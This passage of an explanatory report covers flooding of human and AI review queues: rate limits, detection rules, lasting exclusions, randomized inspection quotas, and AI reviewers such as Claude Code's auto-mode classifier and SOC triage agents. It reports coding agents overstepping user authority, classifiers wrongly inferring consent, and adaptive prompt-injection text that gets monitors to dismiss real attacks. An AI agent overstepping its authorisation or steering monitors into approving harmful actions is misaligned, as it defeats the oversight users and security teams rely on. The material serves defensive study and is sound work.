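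### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test the main claim by giving several groups of reviewers the same stream of agent actions, with a different guard for each group. One guard would escalate every action, and the others would escalate smaller shares. The researchers would count all the dangerous actions that went ahead, including those no one reviewed. If fewer went ahead at a middle escalation rate than at higher or lower rates, the experiment would confirm with human reviewers a result so far shown only in simulation.

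The same experiment could test for suspicion by raising the number of requests suddenly for some reviewers and gradually for others. It should include urgent, legitimate requests so that refusing everything doesn't count as success. To separate the explanations Yu and colleagues consider for rising approval, the experiment could show some reviewers an early mistake by the agent, giving them a reason to trust it less, and let others work without a backlog. A break halfway through would show whether reviewers' reliability recovers.

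Turan suggests that even a small pilot would help. It would help estimate the fatigue curve, but it might be too small to compare guards. If each person faced one dangerous action, and 42 percent of these actions got through in one group and 57 percent in the other, about 170 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and the rates were 90 and 93 percent, each group would need about 1,350. Showing each person several dangerous actions would reduce these numbers, but it would also teach people to expect danger, so they might review more carefully than they do at work.

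## Which ways of limiting and sorting requests withstand a flood?

Most organisations already filter requests before they reach reviewers. Software may limit how many requests one source can send. A detection rule determines whether an event triggers an alert, an exclusion can cancel that alert, and a person or program then chooses which of the remaining items get read. Engineers built these filters mainly for ordinary noise, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from such noise or from mathematical models. A filter that removes 98 percent of everyday alerts may stop a much smaller share of the decoys from an attacker who adapts to it, or may hide the real attack along with the decoys.

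### Limits on who can ask, and how often

The simplest limits apply before a request reaches anyone. A rate limit restricts how many requests a source may send in a given time, and a cap on pending requests restricts how many may wait for an answer at once. Software can also merge duplicates or lock out a source after several refusals.

A lockout works well against repeated login prompts. If a user has a 1 percent chance of accepting each fraudulent prompt, a lockout after three refusals limits the attacker's chance of success to 3 percent, however many prompts the attacker planned to send. The same lockout does much less for a careless reviewer. Someone who approves one harmful request in five has a 49 percent chance of approving at least one before the lockout.

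In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) describe a system that allows one pending request per session and three per user, merges identical retries, and locks out a requester after three refusals. In their simulations, which used assumed error rates for reviewers, limits like these cut the success rate of flooding from 100 percent to between 45 and 60 percent. They could measure flood protection in seven agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent and pause it for approval, and none limited how many requests could pile up.

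All of these limits are meant for attackers who send the requests themselves, as they do with login prompts. In the night analyst's queue, an honest AI sends all 300 requests, and the attacker only provokes it. If the company capped the AI at the 12 requests an hour that the analyst can check, and the AI sent them in random order, the request to isolate the right server would have a 4 percent chance of reaching her in the first hour. That is the same chance as if she had picked 12 at random from the full list. The cap wouldn't increase the number of requests she can check, but it might keep her from rushing, and it would hold the other 288 in the software, where a program could sort them while they wait. A lockout would do harm here, because after the analyst had refused three feints, the AI could no longer ask about the server that mattered.

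Merging helps more in this example if the software merges by origin. Suppose network records show that the suspicious events on the 299 healthy machines all began with connections from the one compromised server. The AI could then send a single request to isolate that server, with the 299 events as evidence, and the flood would have revealed the attacker. An attacker with many machines can spread the events among them, as botnets do when they scan a network, and each machine would then need its own request. But that takes more preparation and exposes more of the attacker's machines.

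Software that merges only requests with identical text will merge very few, because coding agents rarely write the same long command twice. Comparing what the actions would do, and to which files or machines, would catch more repeats, but a loose comparison could group a harmful action with harmless ones.

### Number matching

Number matching is another defence against reflexive approval in login systems. The user must type a number from the login screen into the app on her phone, and without that number she can't stop an attacker's prompts by tapping "approve". CISA, the American cyber security agency, recommended the method in 2022 to organisations that relied on push notifications and couldn't yet move to phishing-resistant logins. Microsoft made it compulsory in its own app in 2023.

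An attacker can still phone the user, pose as IT support and read out the number. Cisco's attacker was already phoning the employee, so number matching might not have prevented that break-in. But number matching does make attacks harder, because a call takes the attacker's time and gives the target a chance to become suspicious, whereas repeating a prompt takes almost no effort.

Approval queues can't simply copy the method. Entering the number shows that the user started the login, but an analyst reviewing a request to isolate a server didn't start it. Making her type the server's name would slow reflexive clicking without showing that the request was sound. The idea works better for an agent doing something its user has just asked for. For instance, a shopping agent's payment request could include a code from the user's order, and the payment system could reject any request without one.

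### Rules that raise fewer needless alerts

Better detection rules leave fewer alerts to limit or merge. Teuwen and Zambon (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, studied the rules of a commercial SOC that monitors networks for other organisations. They had about 30 million alerts from two customers over 390 days, and records of the 42 incidents the SOC reported in that time. Of roughly 280,000 rules meant to prompt an investigation, only 791 raised any alert, and about 80 percent of those raised less than one a day, so a small number of rules caused most of the work.

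Many of the noisy rules had faults that an engineer could fix. One alerted whenever somebody requested the administrator page of a particular web program. Most of its false alarms concerned servers that didn't run the program, and when a server did run it, the alert didn't show whether the visitor had got in. An improved version alerts only if the server's reply shows that it granted access.

To estimate how much each design choice matters, Teuwen and Zambon compared 182 rules in six groups, each of which looked for similar threats.

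| Design of the rule | Effect on needless alerts |
|---|---|
| Detects the attack itself, not something that often accompanies it | 78% fewer, among 81 rules for attacks on public-facing software |
| Alerts only if the attack succeeded | 36% fewer, among nine rules for the Log4j flaw |
| Limits repeated alerts about the same event | 99% fewer, among the same nine rules |
| Makes exceptions for known harmless software | No clear effect, but few rules had exceptions |
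| Uses a broader pattern to catch variants of an attack | More alerts in three of the six groups |

Nine rules are too few for a precise estimate, and the statistical model fitted the data poorly in half of the groups. The last row is probably the most important for a defender because it shows a tradeoff. A broad pattern may catch a new version of an attack that a narrow one misses, but it also matches more harmless traffic.

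Teuwen and Zambon then asked one of the SOC's senior analysts to rewrite a set of noisy rules. On a standard collection of recorded attacks, the new rules still detected every successful attack. Alerts about one web attack fell from 320 to 3. The new rules raised no alert for a failed attempt to guess passwords, as the analyst intended. Over 27 days in the working SOC, they raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the originals, a 98 percent reduction.

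This is strong evidence that better rules can remove a large amount of work. It is weaker evidence that they miss nothing, since a SOC that reports 42 incidents in 390 days can expect only about three in 27 days. In the same records, ten of the 42 incidents set off only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, so deleting rules just because they are old could cause a SOC to miss real incidents.

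A rule that checks whether an attack succeeded also makes feints harder to produce. An outsider who sends traffic that resembles an attack, as the alarm-flooding tools of 2001 did, won't raise an alert. An intruder who already controls a machine inside the network can produce feints more easily, because a staged attack on that machine can succeed. Failed attacks are sometimes worth an alert, though. Teuwen and Zambon point out that a failed attack from one of the organisation's own computers may mean that somebody has already taken over that computer.

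### One alert on a crowded screen

Fewer needless alerts should help analysts notice the important ones, and a controlled experiment supports this. In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) had 124 master's students work as SOC analysts in 63 small groups. The students watched recorded traffic from a university network, containing two staged attacks, for 50 minutes. The noisier set-up used the detection software's default rules. For the quieter one, the researchers switched off 14 percent of the active rules. These rules reported things the university didn't mind, such as chat programs and the anonymous browsing network Tor. Both set-ups produced the same alerts about the staged attacks.

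| Staged attack | Groups that reported it, noisier set-up | Groups that reported it, quieter set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Raised one high-priority alert | 9 of 32 (28%) | 17 of 31 (55%) |
| Raised several high-priority alerts | 10 of 32 (31%) | 12 of 31 (39%) |

Students whose screens showed fewer alerts were much more likely to find the attack that raised a single alert. That difference is only just statistically significant, and the difference for the other attack was smaller and could easily be due to chance. A plausible explanation is that a single alert is easy to miss on a busy screen, while several alerts about the same machine still stand out. If so, a flood would most help an attacker whose real activity raises few alerts.

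Rosso and colleagues didn't test a deliberate flood, and their students worked under different conditions from professional analysts. The students knew that at least one attack was coming, could earn exam credit for finding the attacker, and weren't penalised for false reports. The quieter screen helped them find more attacks but didn't make them more selective, since the groups using it also submitted slightly more reports about things other than the staged attacks, 60 against 54.

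Switching off rules means losing whatever they could have detected. The university had decided that Tor use was not its SOC's concern, which is reasonable for an open campus. But an intruder sending stolen data out through Tor would no longer trigger those rules, so the soundness of the decision depends on how well the organisation judges what it can safely ignore.

### Exclusions that nobody removes

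An exclusion is narrower because it silences a rule only in particular circumstances. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes a rule that alerts when important scheduled tasks are deleted on a Windows computer. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus software delete and then restore such tasks, so each upgrade raised an alert. A maintainer fixed this by excluding changes made by the computer's system account rather than a person's.

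Exclusions like this usually make sense when someone writes them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran analysed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many security products use. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 percent were still in force after three years. About half of the removals came within six months, and hardly any came after two years.

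The software that identified these changes made some mistakes. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83 percent of the exclusions it reported that could be judged, which would put the true number nearer to 1,360. The ratio of additions to withdrawals is more reliable, since errors affect both counts.

One rule shows how exclusions build up. It detects a step that ransomware often takes just before encrypting a victim's files, but backup programs take the same step. Over the years, maintainers added 27 exclusions. They kept 24 and replaced the other three with the same exclusions spelled differently. In October 2022 a maintainer excluded every program in the standard Windows program folders and left a note asking users to replace this with the exact programs they had. Three and a half years later, the broad exclusion was still in the public rule, and every organisation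 that had adopted the rule unchanged had it too.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because they stop the time-wasting alerts that are people's main reason to reconsider a rule. Consistent with this, exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the collection's only defence against some attack technique as on rules with others to back them up. Only 71 exclusions were on sole-defence rules, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

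### How a flood could leave a lasting blind spot

This persistence means a flood could benefit an attacker long after it ends. Suppose an intruder keeps causing harmless events that set off one rule. Analysts investigate a few dozen, find nothing wrong, and write an exclusion for a feature the events share. The alerts stop, which seems to confirm that the exclusion was right. If the intruder can later give malicious activity the same feature, that activity won't set off the rule.

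Dhananjeyan and Kumaran observed no attackers and no working SOCs, so this danger is plausible but undocumented. Two of their findings make it more credible. Of the exclusions that depend on a file's name or location, 64 percent describe something an unprivileged program could imitate. The exclusions are also public, so an attacker can look for an existing gap instead of creating one. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also cite an experiment in which Uetz and colleagues evaded nearly half of a set of widely used detection rules in a real company's network.

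An expiry date would help, because an exclusion would then lapse unless somebody decided to keep it. At least 1,381 of the exclusions in the collection were still in force at the end of the study, so a yearly expiry would give its maintainers about 27 decisions a week. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest starting with exclusions that are both broad and easy to imitate, which make up 12 percent of the file-based ones. Another 18 percent are narrow and hard to imitate, and can stay as they are.

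Advising an overwhelmed team against writing exclusions helps only if the team has another way to shorten its queue. During a flood, it could write exclusions that expire after a few hours, or keep a noisy rule running without requiring anyone to investigate its alerts. The SOC in *Ruling the Unruly* treats about 9,000 rules this second way, using their alerts only to look for hidden threats or to add context to investigations that other alerts have started. This preserves the evidence, although nobody may look at it until something else goes wrong.

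An AI agent could likewise let "don't ask again" permissions expire at the end of each session, so that permissions granted during a flood of prompts wouldn't carry over into later sessions.

### Separate quotas and unpredictable inspection

After all this filtering, more items may remain than people can read. If reviewers always read the most important ones first, attackers can exploit that predictability. *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, a 2017 paper by Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, considers an organisation that inspects only alerts from its most valuable systems. An attacker who learns this can work on the less valuable systems indefinitely. The paper proposes choosing which alerts to inspect partly at random, with probabilities that take the attacker's likely response into account.

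For example, suppose an organisation receives 50 alerts in class A and 50 in class B, and can inspect 50 in total. A missed attack does 10 units of damage in class A and 4 in class B. Inspecting an alert always reveals whether it is an attack. The attacker knows the organisation's policy, makes one attack, and picks the class in which it will do more damage on average.

If analysts inspect all of class A and none of class B, the attacker picks B, and the organisation loses 4. If they inspect a random share a of class A and a random share b of class B, the expected loss is the larger of these two amounts:

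10 × (1 − a)  and  4 × (1 − b)

With 50 inspections for 100 alerts, a and b must add up to 1. Inspecting more of class A reduces the first amount but increases the second, so the organisation does best when they are equal. This happens when analysts inspect about 71 percent of class A and 29 percent of class B, which gives an expected loss of 2.9. Knowing the policy doesn't help the attacker beat it, because nobody knows in advance which alerts the analysts will draw.

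If the attacker adds 50 harmless alerts to class B, the organisation's best response is to inspect two thirds of class A and one sixth of class B, but its expected loss still rises to 3.3.

A simpler policy is to give each class its own quota, for example 36 inspections for class A and 14 for class B, and choose alerts at random within each class. The table compares this policy with others under several floods. One of the others is a shared queue from which analysts take alerts at random regardless of class.

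| Alerts waiting | Shared queue | Class A first | Fixed quotas | Best random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 A and 50 B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 50 A and 100 B | 6.7 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 50 A and 350 B | 8.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 100 A and 50 B | 6.7 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The shared queue does worst in every row, because feints crowd out the alerts that matter most. Quotas prevent this, since analysts still inspect 36 alerts in class A however many feints the attacker adds to class B. The best random policy does slightly better than fixed quotas when class B grows, but it has to change as the number of alerts changes.

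Randomness helps less as the flood grows. Inspecting class A first gives an expected loss of 4. Randomness cuts this to 2.9 without a flood, but only to 3.8 with 300 extra alerts in class B, because analysts can then inspect only a very small share of that class.

The attacker gains much more by flooding class A, where 50 extra alerts do more damage than 300 in class B under any of the last three policies. Fixed quotas then do worse than inspecting class A first, because they reserve 14 inspections for class B when class A needs them more. Quotas protect each class from floods in the others, but not from a flood of its own. Organisations therefore need to make it hard to fake an alert in the top class, for instance with rules that check whether an attack succeeded. They could also set a quota for each source within the class, so that one compromised machine can't use up all the class's inspections.

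In the example, the attacker knows the full policy, which is a cautious assumption. If the attacker knew nothing and picked a class at random, inspecting class A first would lose only 2 on average, while the random policy would lose 2.9. Randomising therefore protects against an attacker who has studied the organisation but increases losses against one who hasn't. Schlenker and colleagues think this trade-off is worthwhile for the US Air Force, whose adversaries can probe its networks to find out how it responds.

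Random inspection has another advantage when someone attacks repeatedly. If an attacker makes ten attacks in class B and analysts sample 29 percent of the class, there is a 97 percent chance that they will inspect at least one. With the 50 extra alerts, the chance is still 84 percent. If analysts always inspect class A first and never reach class B, the chance is zero. The higher chance of inspection under random sampling could deter some attackers. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), which deals with the misuse of databases, models attackers who weigh what they could gain against the likelihood and consequences of being caught, and who may decide not to act. However, the paper is concerned with insiders and other would-be rule-breakers, who have more to lose than an anonymous criminal abroad.

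### From the model to a real queue

Real organisations have many classes of alert and several analysts, some of whom are faster than others or better at recognising certain attacks. Schlenker and colleagues define a class by an alert's source system and severity, and let each kind of attack produce alerts of different severities with different probabilities. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. It is much easier if each analyst takes the same time over every type of alert.

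A calculated policy can also be impossible to carry out. If each alert takes an analyst 40 percent of a shift, she can finish only two per shift, but simple division gives 2.5, an average that no schedule can reach. Schlenker and colleagues developed methods that search for a good policy using whole numbers of alerts.

Others have proposed randomising the order in which analysts work through alerts. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, by Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, covers both outside intruders and insiders who misuse their access. In a related talk about computers that control machinery, *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Laszka (2017) described a defender who picks an order for the alert types at random from a weighted list. Analysts work through the types in that order until their time runs out. Laszka modelled an attacker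 who sees the defender's probabilities before choosing an attack, and concluded that simple strategies are "very vulnerable".

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) points out that earlier models set their priorities before anyone has seen how many alerts arrive. The model by Schlenker and colleagues also assumes that both sides know the usual number of alerts, which they can estimate from past averages. An attacker who triples the number overnight makes those averages useless. The table suggests that old quotas remain nearly as good as new ones if the flood is in class B, but not if it is in class A, where the old quotas lose 6.4 and new ones lose 5. An organisation that uses quotas should therefore recalculate them when the number of alerts in an important class jumps.

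Random inspection may be hard to defend after something goes wrong. An analyst who skipped a high-severity alert because a program assigned her a minor one would struggle to explain this to her manager, even if the policy was the best available. Quotas may be a more practical compromise because they are easy to explain and give every class some chance of inspection.

The calculation above treats every uninspected attack as a success, which fits alerts and fail-open approval queues. In a fail-closed queue, the harm comes from useful actions that never happen, so the organisation would have to assign losses to those as well.

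The table below sets out what each design protects and what an organisation gives up by using it.

| Design | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits, pending caps and lockouts | Reviewers from endless repetition by one source | Urgent requests, if an attacker can provoke an honest AI into using up its allowance |
| Merging by origin | Time that reviewers would spend on repeats | Separate judgement of each action in the group |
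| Number matching | Users from approving logins they didn't start | A little convenience, and it doesn't stop a persuasive caller |
| Rules that check for success | Analysts from cheap imitations of attacks | Early warning from attempts that fail |
| Switching off irrelevant rules | The visibility of attacks that raise a single alert | Any sign of an intruder in the activity those rules covered |
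| Exclusions | Analysts from a known harmless cause | Detection in those circumstances, often for years |
| Separate quotas | Each class of alert from floods in the others | Flexibility, especially when the flood is in the most important class |
| Random inspection | Low-priority classes from an attacker who knows the policy | Certainty that someone will read every important alert |

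## Can AI reviewers absorb the load?

Even with good limits, rules and quotas, a large flood leaves more requests than people can read. A second AI could read all of them, whether they are actions an agent proposes or alerts a detector raises, and pass only some to a person. Language models are fast and cheap enough to do this. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested them on alerts from a simulated technology company. Each alert took between 0.9 and 6.1 seconds and cost less than a cent. At the slowest speed, a model would get through the night analyst's 300 requests in about half an hour, for under three dollars. The main concern is how many real threats it would miss, especially if somebody is trying to deceive it.

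### How auto mode checks an agent's actions

The best-documented AI reviewer is Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026, and by mid-November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The agent can read and search files without the reviewer's approval because neither action changes anything. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier that outperformed Anthropic's paid testers. The classifier follows written rules about what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security settings and running code from untrusted sources.

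The classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second pass reasons about the case and makes the final decision. On 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, Anthropic found that the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, while the two passes together blocked 0.4 percent. But in 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, adding the second pass raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two passes together could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

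When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending the user's code or passwords to an outside site. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

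The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the decision, and text that an attacker has planted on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also lacks some facts it needs. If the agent tries to cancel a job, for example, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the job belongs to the user.

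### Tests of auto mode

Besides running the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that worked, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier's miss rate then fell from 12 to 7 percent.

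Those figures include attacks that Anthropic had seen. On a separate set that Apollo kept secret, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied. But 7 percent is an average over many attacks, and a real attacker who finds one that works can keep using it.

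The evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode than with manual approval (2.4 against 6.3 percent), and the gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flagged each kind of session. If it flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, the rate of serious harm per session would have been slightly higher in auto mode.

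A third test concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The company Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Claude models with the permission checks switched off, so the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without the classifier's help. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence of an automatic reviewer's value. Attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8 percent with its own AI reviewer, a reduction of about 70 percent.

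### Attackers who keep trying

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he doubts that it can stop deliberate attacks. For example, a software package could come with routine-looking set-up instructions that cause the agent to run harmful code, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would prevent this. He asked for more independent testing, and said he would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Later that month, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80 percent of the time.

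That result is compatible with the perfect score in Trajectory Labs' test. That test used a fixed set of attacks prepared against an older Claude model, whereas Rehberger was looking for a weakness in auto mode itself.

Canale measured how much persistence helps. In his simulation, a language model decided which security alerts to close, and an attacker could write some of the text in them. Adding fixed commands to the model, such as an instruction to call the alert harmless, hardly ever worked. A program that saw each verdict and then revised its text did much better. Against the smaller of two Google models, it got 22 percent of the attacks it targeted dismissed on the first attempt and 56 percent within eight. Against the larger model, Gemini 4, it succeeded 17 percent of the time on the first attempt, and three more attempts didn't help. (These figures leave out attacks that the models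 had already dismissed without any added text.)

The text that worked gave an ordinary-sounding reason for the suspicious activity. Telling a model to treat such text as data rather than instructions doesn't solve this, because a false explanation is also data. Auto mode reduces the problem by keeping most outside text away from the classifier. A SOC can't fully copy this, because attackers write some of the evidence in alerts.

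### AI triage in security operations centres

Tests of AI on security alerts have produced very different results, partly because they set different tasks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), the two best models correctly judged 96 and 98 of 100 laboratory alerts, each supplied with a recording of the relevant network traffic. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the AI started with only the alert and had to search four days of logs for evidence. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent that investigates incidents.

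| Test | Threats missed |
|---|---|
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, two best models | 0% and 4% |
| *SIR-Bench* | 3% |
| *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, five common designs | 40–70% |
| The same alerts, new design with an independent challenger | 3% |
| Canale, models free to close any alert | 31–44% of attacks already detected |

The five common designs often failed because they took a lack of evidence to mean that an alert was safe. When their searches found nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88 percent of the attack alerts. Asking the AI to check its own work made the results worse. On review, one design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

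The new design splits the work between several AI agents. One proposes a decision, another looks for flaws in it without sharing the first one's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The design missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts and escalated 18.4 percent of all alerts, but the test was too narrow to show how well it would handle a varied mix of attacks. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed only 2.2 percent of attack alerts.

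A low miss rate also doesn't guarantee a manageable workload. The agent in *SIR-Bench* caught 97 percent of threats but cleared only 73 percent of false alarms. At the supercomputing centre NCSA, which had about 24,000 alerts a day, clearing harmless alerts at that rate would leave some 6,400 a day for people to review, far more than its nine staff could check.

### When analysts see the AI's verdict

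*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how an AI agent changes analysts' work. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. He gave each of 167 outside analysts 25 emails that employees had reported as possible phishing. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict and reasons for each email, with the emails it judged malicious at the front of the queue.

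In the commercial product, analysts don't review emails that the agent considers harmless. Bono calculated that they would therefore find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI, with about 83 percent of the gain coming from the agent's sorting. The calculation assumes that the agent is always right, as it was on the 93 emails in the study, only 11 of which were malicious. If it missed one malicious email in five and one in five of its warnings was wrong, analysts would find about five times as many per minute. They would then catch 70 percent of malicious emails, compared with 79 percent without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

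Bono also deliberately gave analysts some wrong verdicts. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, 46 percent of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the threat, compared with 17 percent of those working without AI. Bono concludes that people gain little by rereading emails the agent has cleared.

His figures also support a different conclusion, that analysts should still reread some of the email. If the agent misses one malicious email in five and analysts reread everything, they would still catch 54 percent of what it missed, and their overall detection would rise from 70 to about 81 percent. Rereading everything would give up most of the time saved, but a team could reread a random sample with the agent's verdicts hidden, which would also show how often the agent was wrong.

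The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) likewise found that analysts with AI help were faster and more accurate than those without it. Its partner in the study was Dropzone AI, which sells AI analysts.

Most of the research comes from less realistic settings. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and found only nine that used real SOC data or a working deployment. Four of those nine share an author with the survey. Only one of the 87 tested a system in more than one environment, which matters because a model may just learn that a particular computer is always harmless. Tests against attackers who adapt were rare, particularly for systems that rank alerts or use language models. The survey's search ended in April 2026, so it missed the newest tests, but its conclusion that the evidence doesn't yet support full autonomy for critical decisions still seems right.

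### Mistakes that repeat

AI reviewers don't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session had lasted. But it can get the same kind of case wrong again and again.

In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), an AI agent checked warnings from software that scans code for security flaws. It dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22 percent, as false alarms. It missed less than 3 percent of several classic kinds of flaw, in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive part of the program, but a far larger share of other kinds, which were harder to recognise by following the data through the code.

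An attacker can exploit this pattern. Suppose an attack requires five harmful actions, and a reviewer misses 22 percent of harmful actions at random. The chance that all five get through is 0.22⁵, or about 1 in 2,000. If the reviewer instead misses every action of one kind and catches the rest, an attacker who can stick to that kind gets all five through. A second copy of the same AI would probably make the same mistakes, so it would add little protection.

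Training can also make a reviewer too willing to dismiss alerts. Canale trained a small model with a system of rewards. It earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an attack to a person earned half a point, and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, closing it therefore pays better on average when

1 − 2p > 0.5p

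which is true whenever p is below 0.4. A model following these rewards would do best to close an alert even if it thought there was a 35 percent chance of an attack. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36 percent of alerts about kinds of attack it hadn't seen. In six training runs the figure rose to between 43 and 86 percent. Canale couldn't confirm that the rewards were the cause, and a fivefold penalty for closing an attack gave mixed results.

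Limiting what the model could decide worked better. In Canale's recommended system, fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close any other alert only if it reports at least 90 percent confidence. In three simulations, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts whatever the model decided. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4's decisions, and it missed none of them. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further simulations, Gemini 4 missed 4 of 23 such attacks.

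### What reaches people

An AI reviewer changes the mix of cases that people see. If an agent took 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous, a classifier with auto mode's measured error rates would flag about four dangerous actions and four harmless ones for human review. Half of the human reviewer's queue would then be dangerous, compared with 0.5 percent if they reviewed every action. This should help, because people miss fewer threats when threats are common. But the reviewer would never see the fifth dangerous action.

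The cases that still reach the human reviewer are likely to be harder, and she may have less practice. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a survey of security teams by Swimlane, a security automation company. The survey found that AI was reducing repetitive work, but some staff felt their careers might suffer. Junior analysts traditionally learn on routine alerts, so a team that hands all of those to AI will need another way to train them.

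A flood of feints could undo much of the benefit. Fixed rules like Canale's send the riskiest alerts straight to people, so an attacker who can make feints look risky enough can still fill their queue. If the AI is allowed to dismiss alarming cases too, it can absorb the flood, but an attacker may trick it into dismissing the real attack as well. Better evidence eases this trade-off. In the night analyst's case, a reviewer that saw only the defensive AI's evidence would probably agree that all 300 servers looked compromised, but access to network records might change its conclusion.

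None of these tests deliberately flooded an AI reviewer. The closest was a simulation, without a language model, in which Canale made the company ten times larger. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, one detection system went from finding 62 percent of attacks to finding 32 percent. The software easily handled the extra events, but the attacks were mixed in with far more noise while the amount of human attention stayed the same.

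### Does an AI's approval count as human approval?

A deferential AI that asks another AI for approval, instead of a person, may or may not have met the requirement for human approval.

The argument for counting the AI's approval is that people delegate decisions all the time. A manager may let software approve any payment under $100, and those payments still have her authority because she set the limit and can change it. Similarly, someone who uses auto mode can add rules or switch it off. If approval is meant to prevent harm, a classifier that catches most dangerous commands does that better than a person who approves nearly all of them. Requiring a person to approve every action can also lead users to turn off the checks altogether. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro tried to avoid both extremes before auto mode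 existed. He built a tool that approved the routine 90 percent of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person.

The argument against relying on AI reviewers is that the classifier only predicts what the user would allow. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, used tasks where the user's goal was clear but the limits on the agent weren't. It reports a miss rate significantly higher than Anthropic's 17 percent, particularly because the classifier doesn't check file edits inside the project.

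Human approval also makes somebody responsible for the decision. An engineer who uses auto mode told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens", but it is hard to take responsibility for an action you never saw. The agent and its reviewer may also come from the same company and share blind spots, in which case the reviewer isn't the independent check that a person would be.

Both arguments are partly right, and the answer depends on how precisely the user has stated what the agent may do. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested this with the AI reviewers in three coding agents, using actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The table shows how a written statement of the agent's authority changed the reviewers' decisions.

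| Coding agent | Unauthorised actions missed, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The test included only 24 to 84 unauthorised actions per product, but the improvements were large. Using a stronger model without such a statement didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Misses fell for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and Claude Code blocks any action its reviewer gives no verdict on.

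If a user has written that the agent may delete test databases over a month old, she has approved those deletions, and the AI reviewer only has to check that a database fits the description. If she has merely switched on auto mode, she hasn't approved any particular deletion. A deferential agent could reasonably accept another AI's approval in the first case and ask a person in the second, at least when the deletion would be hard to undo. It should also ask a person before anyone widens its permissions, or two AIs could gradually expand them without her. The logs should record which decisions a person made and which an AI made on her behalf.

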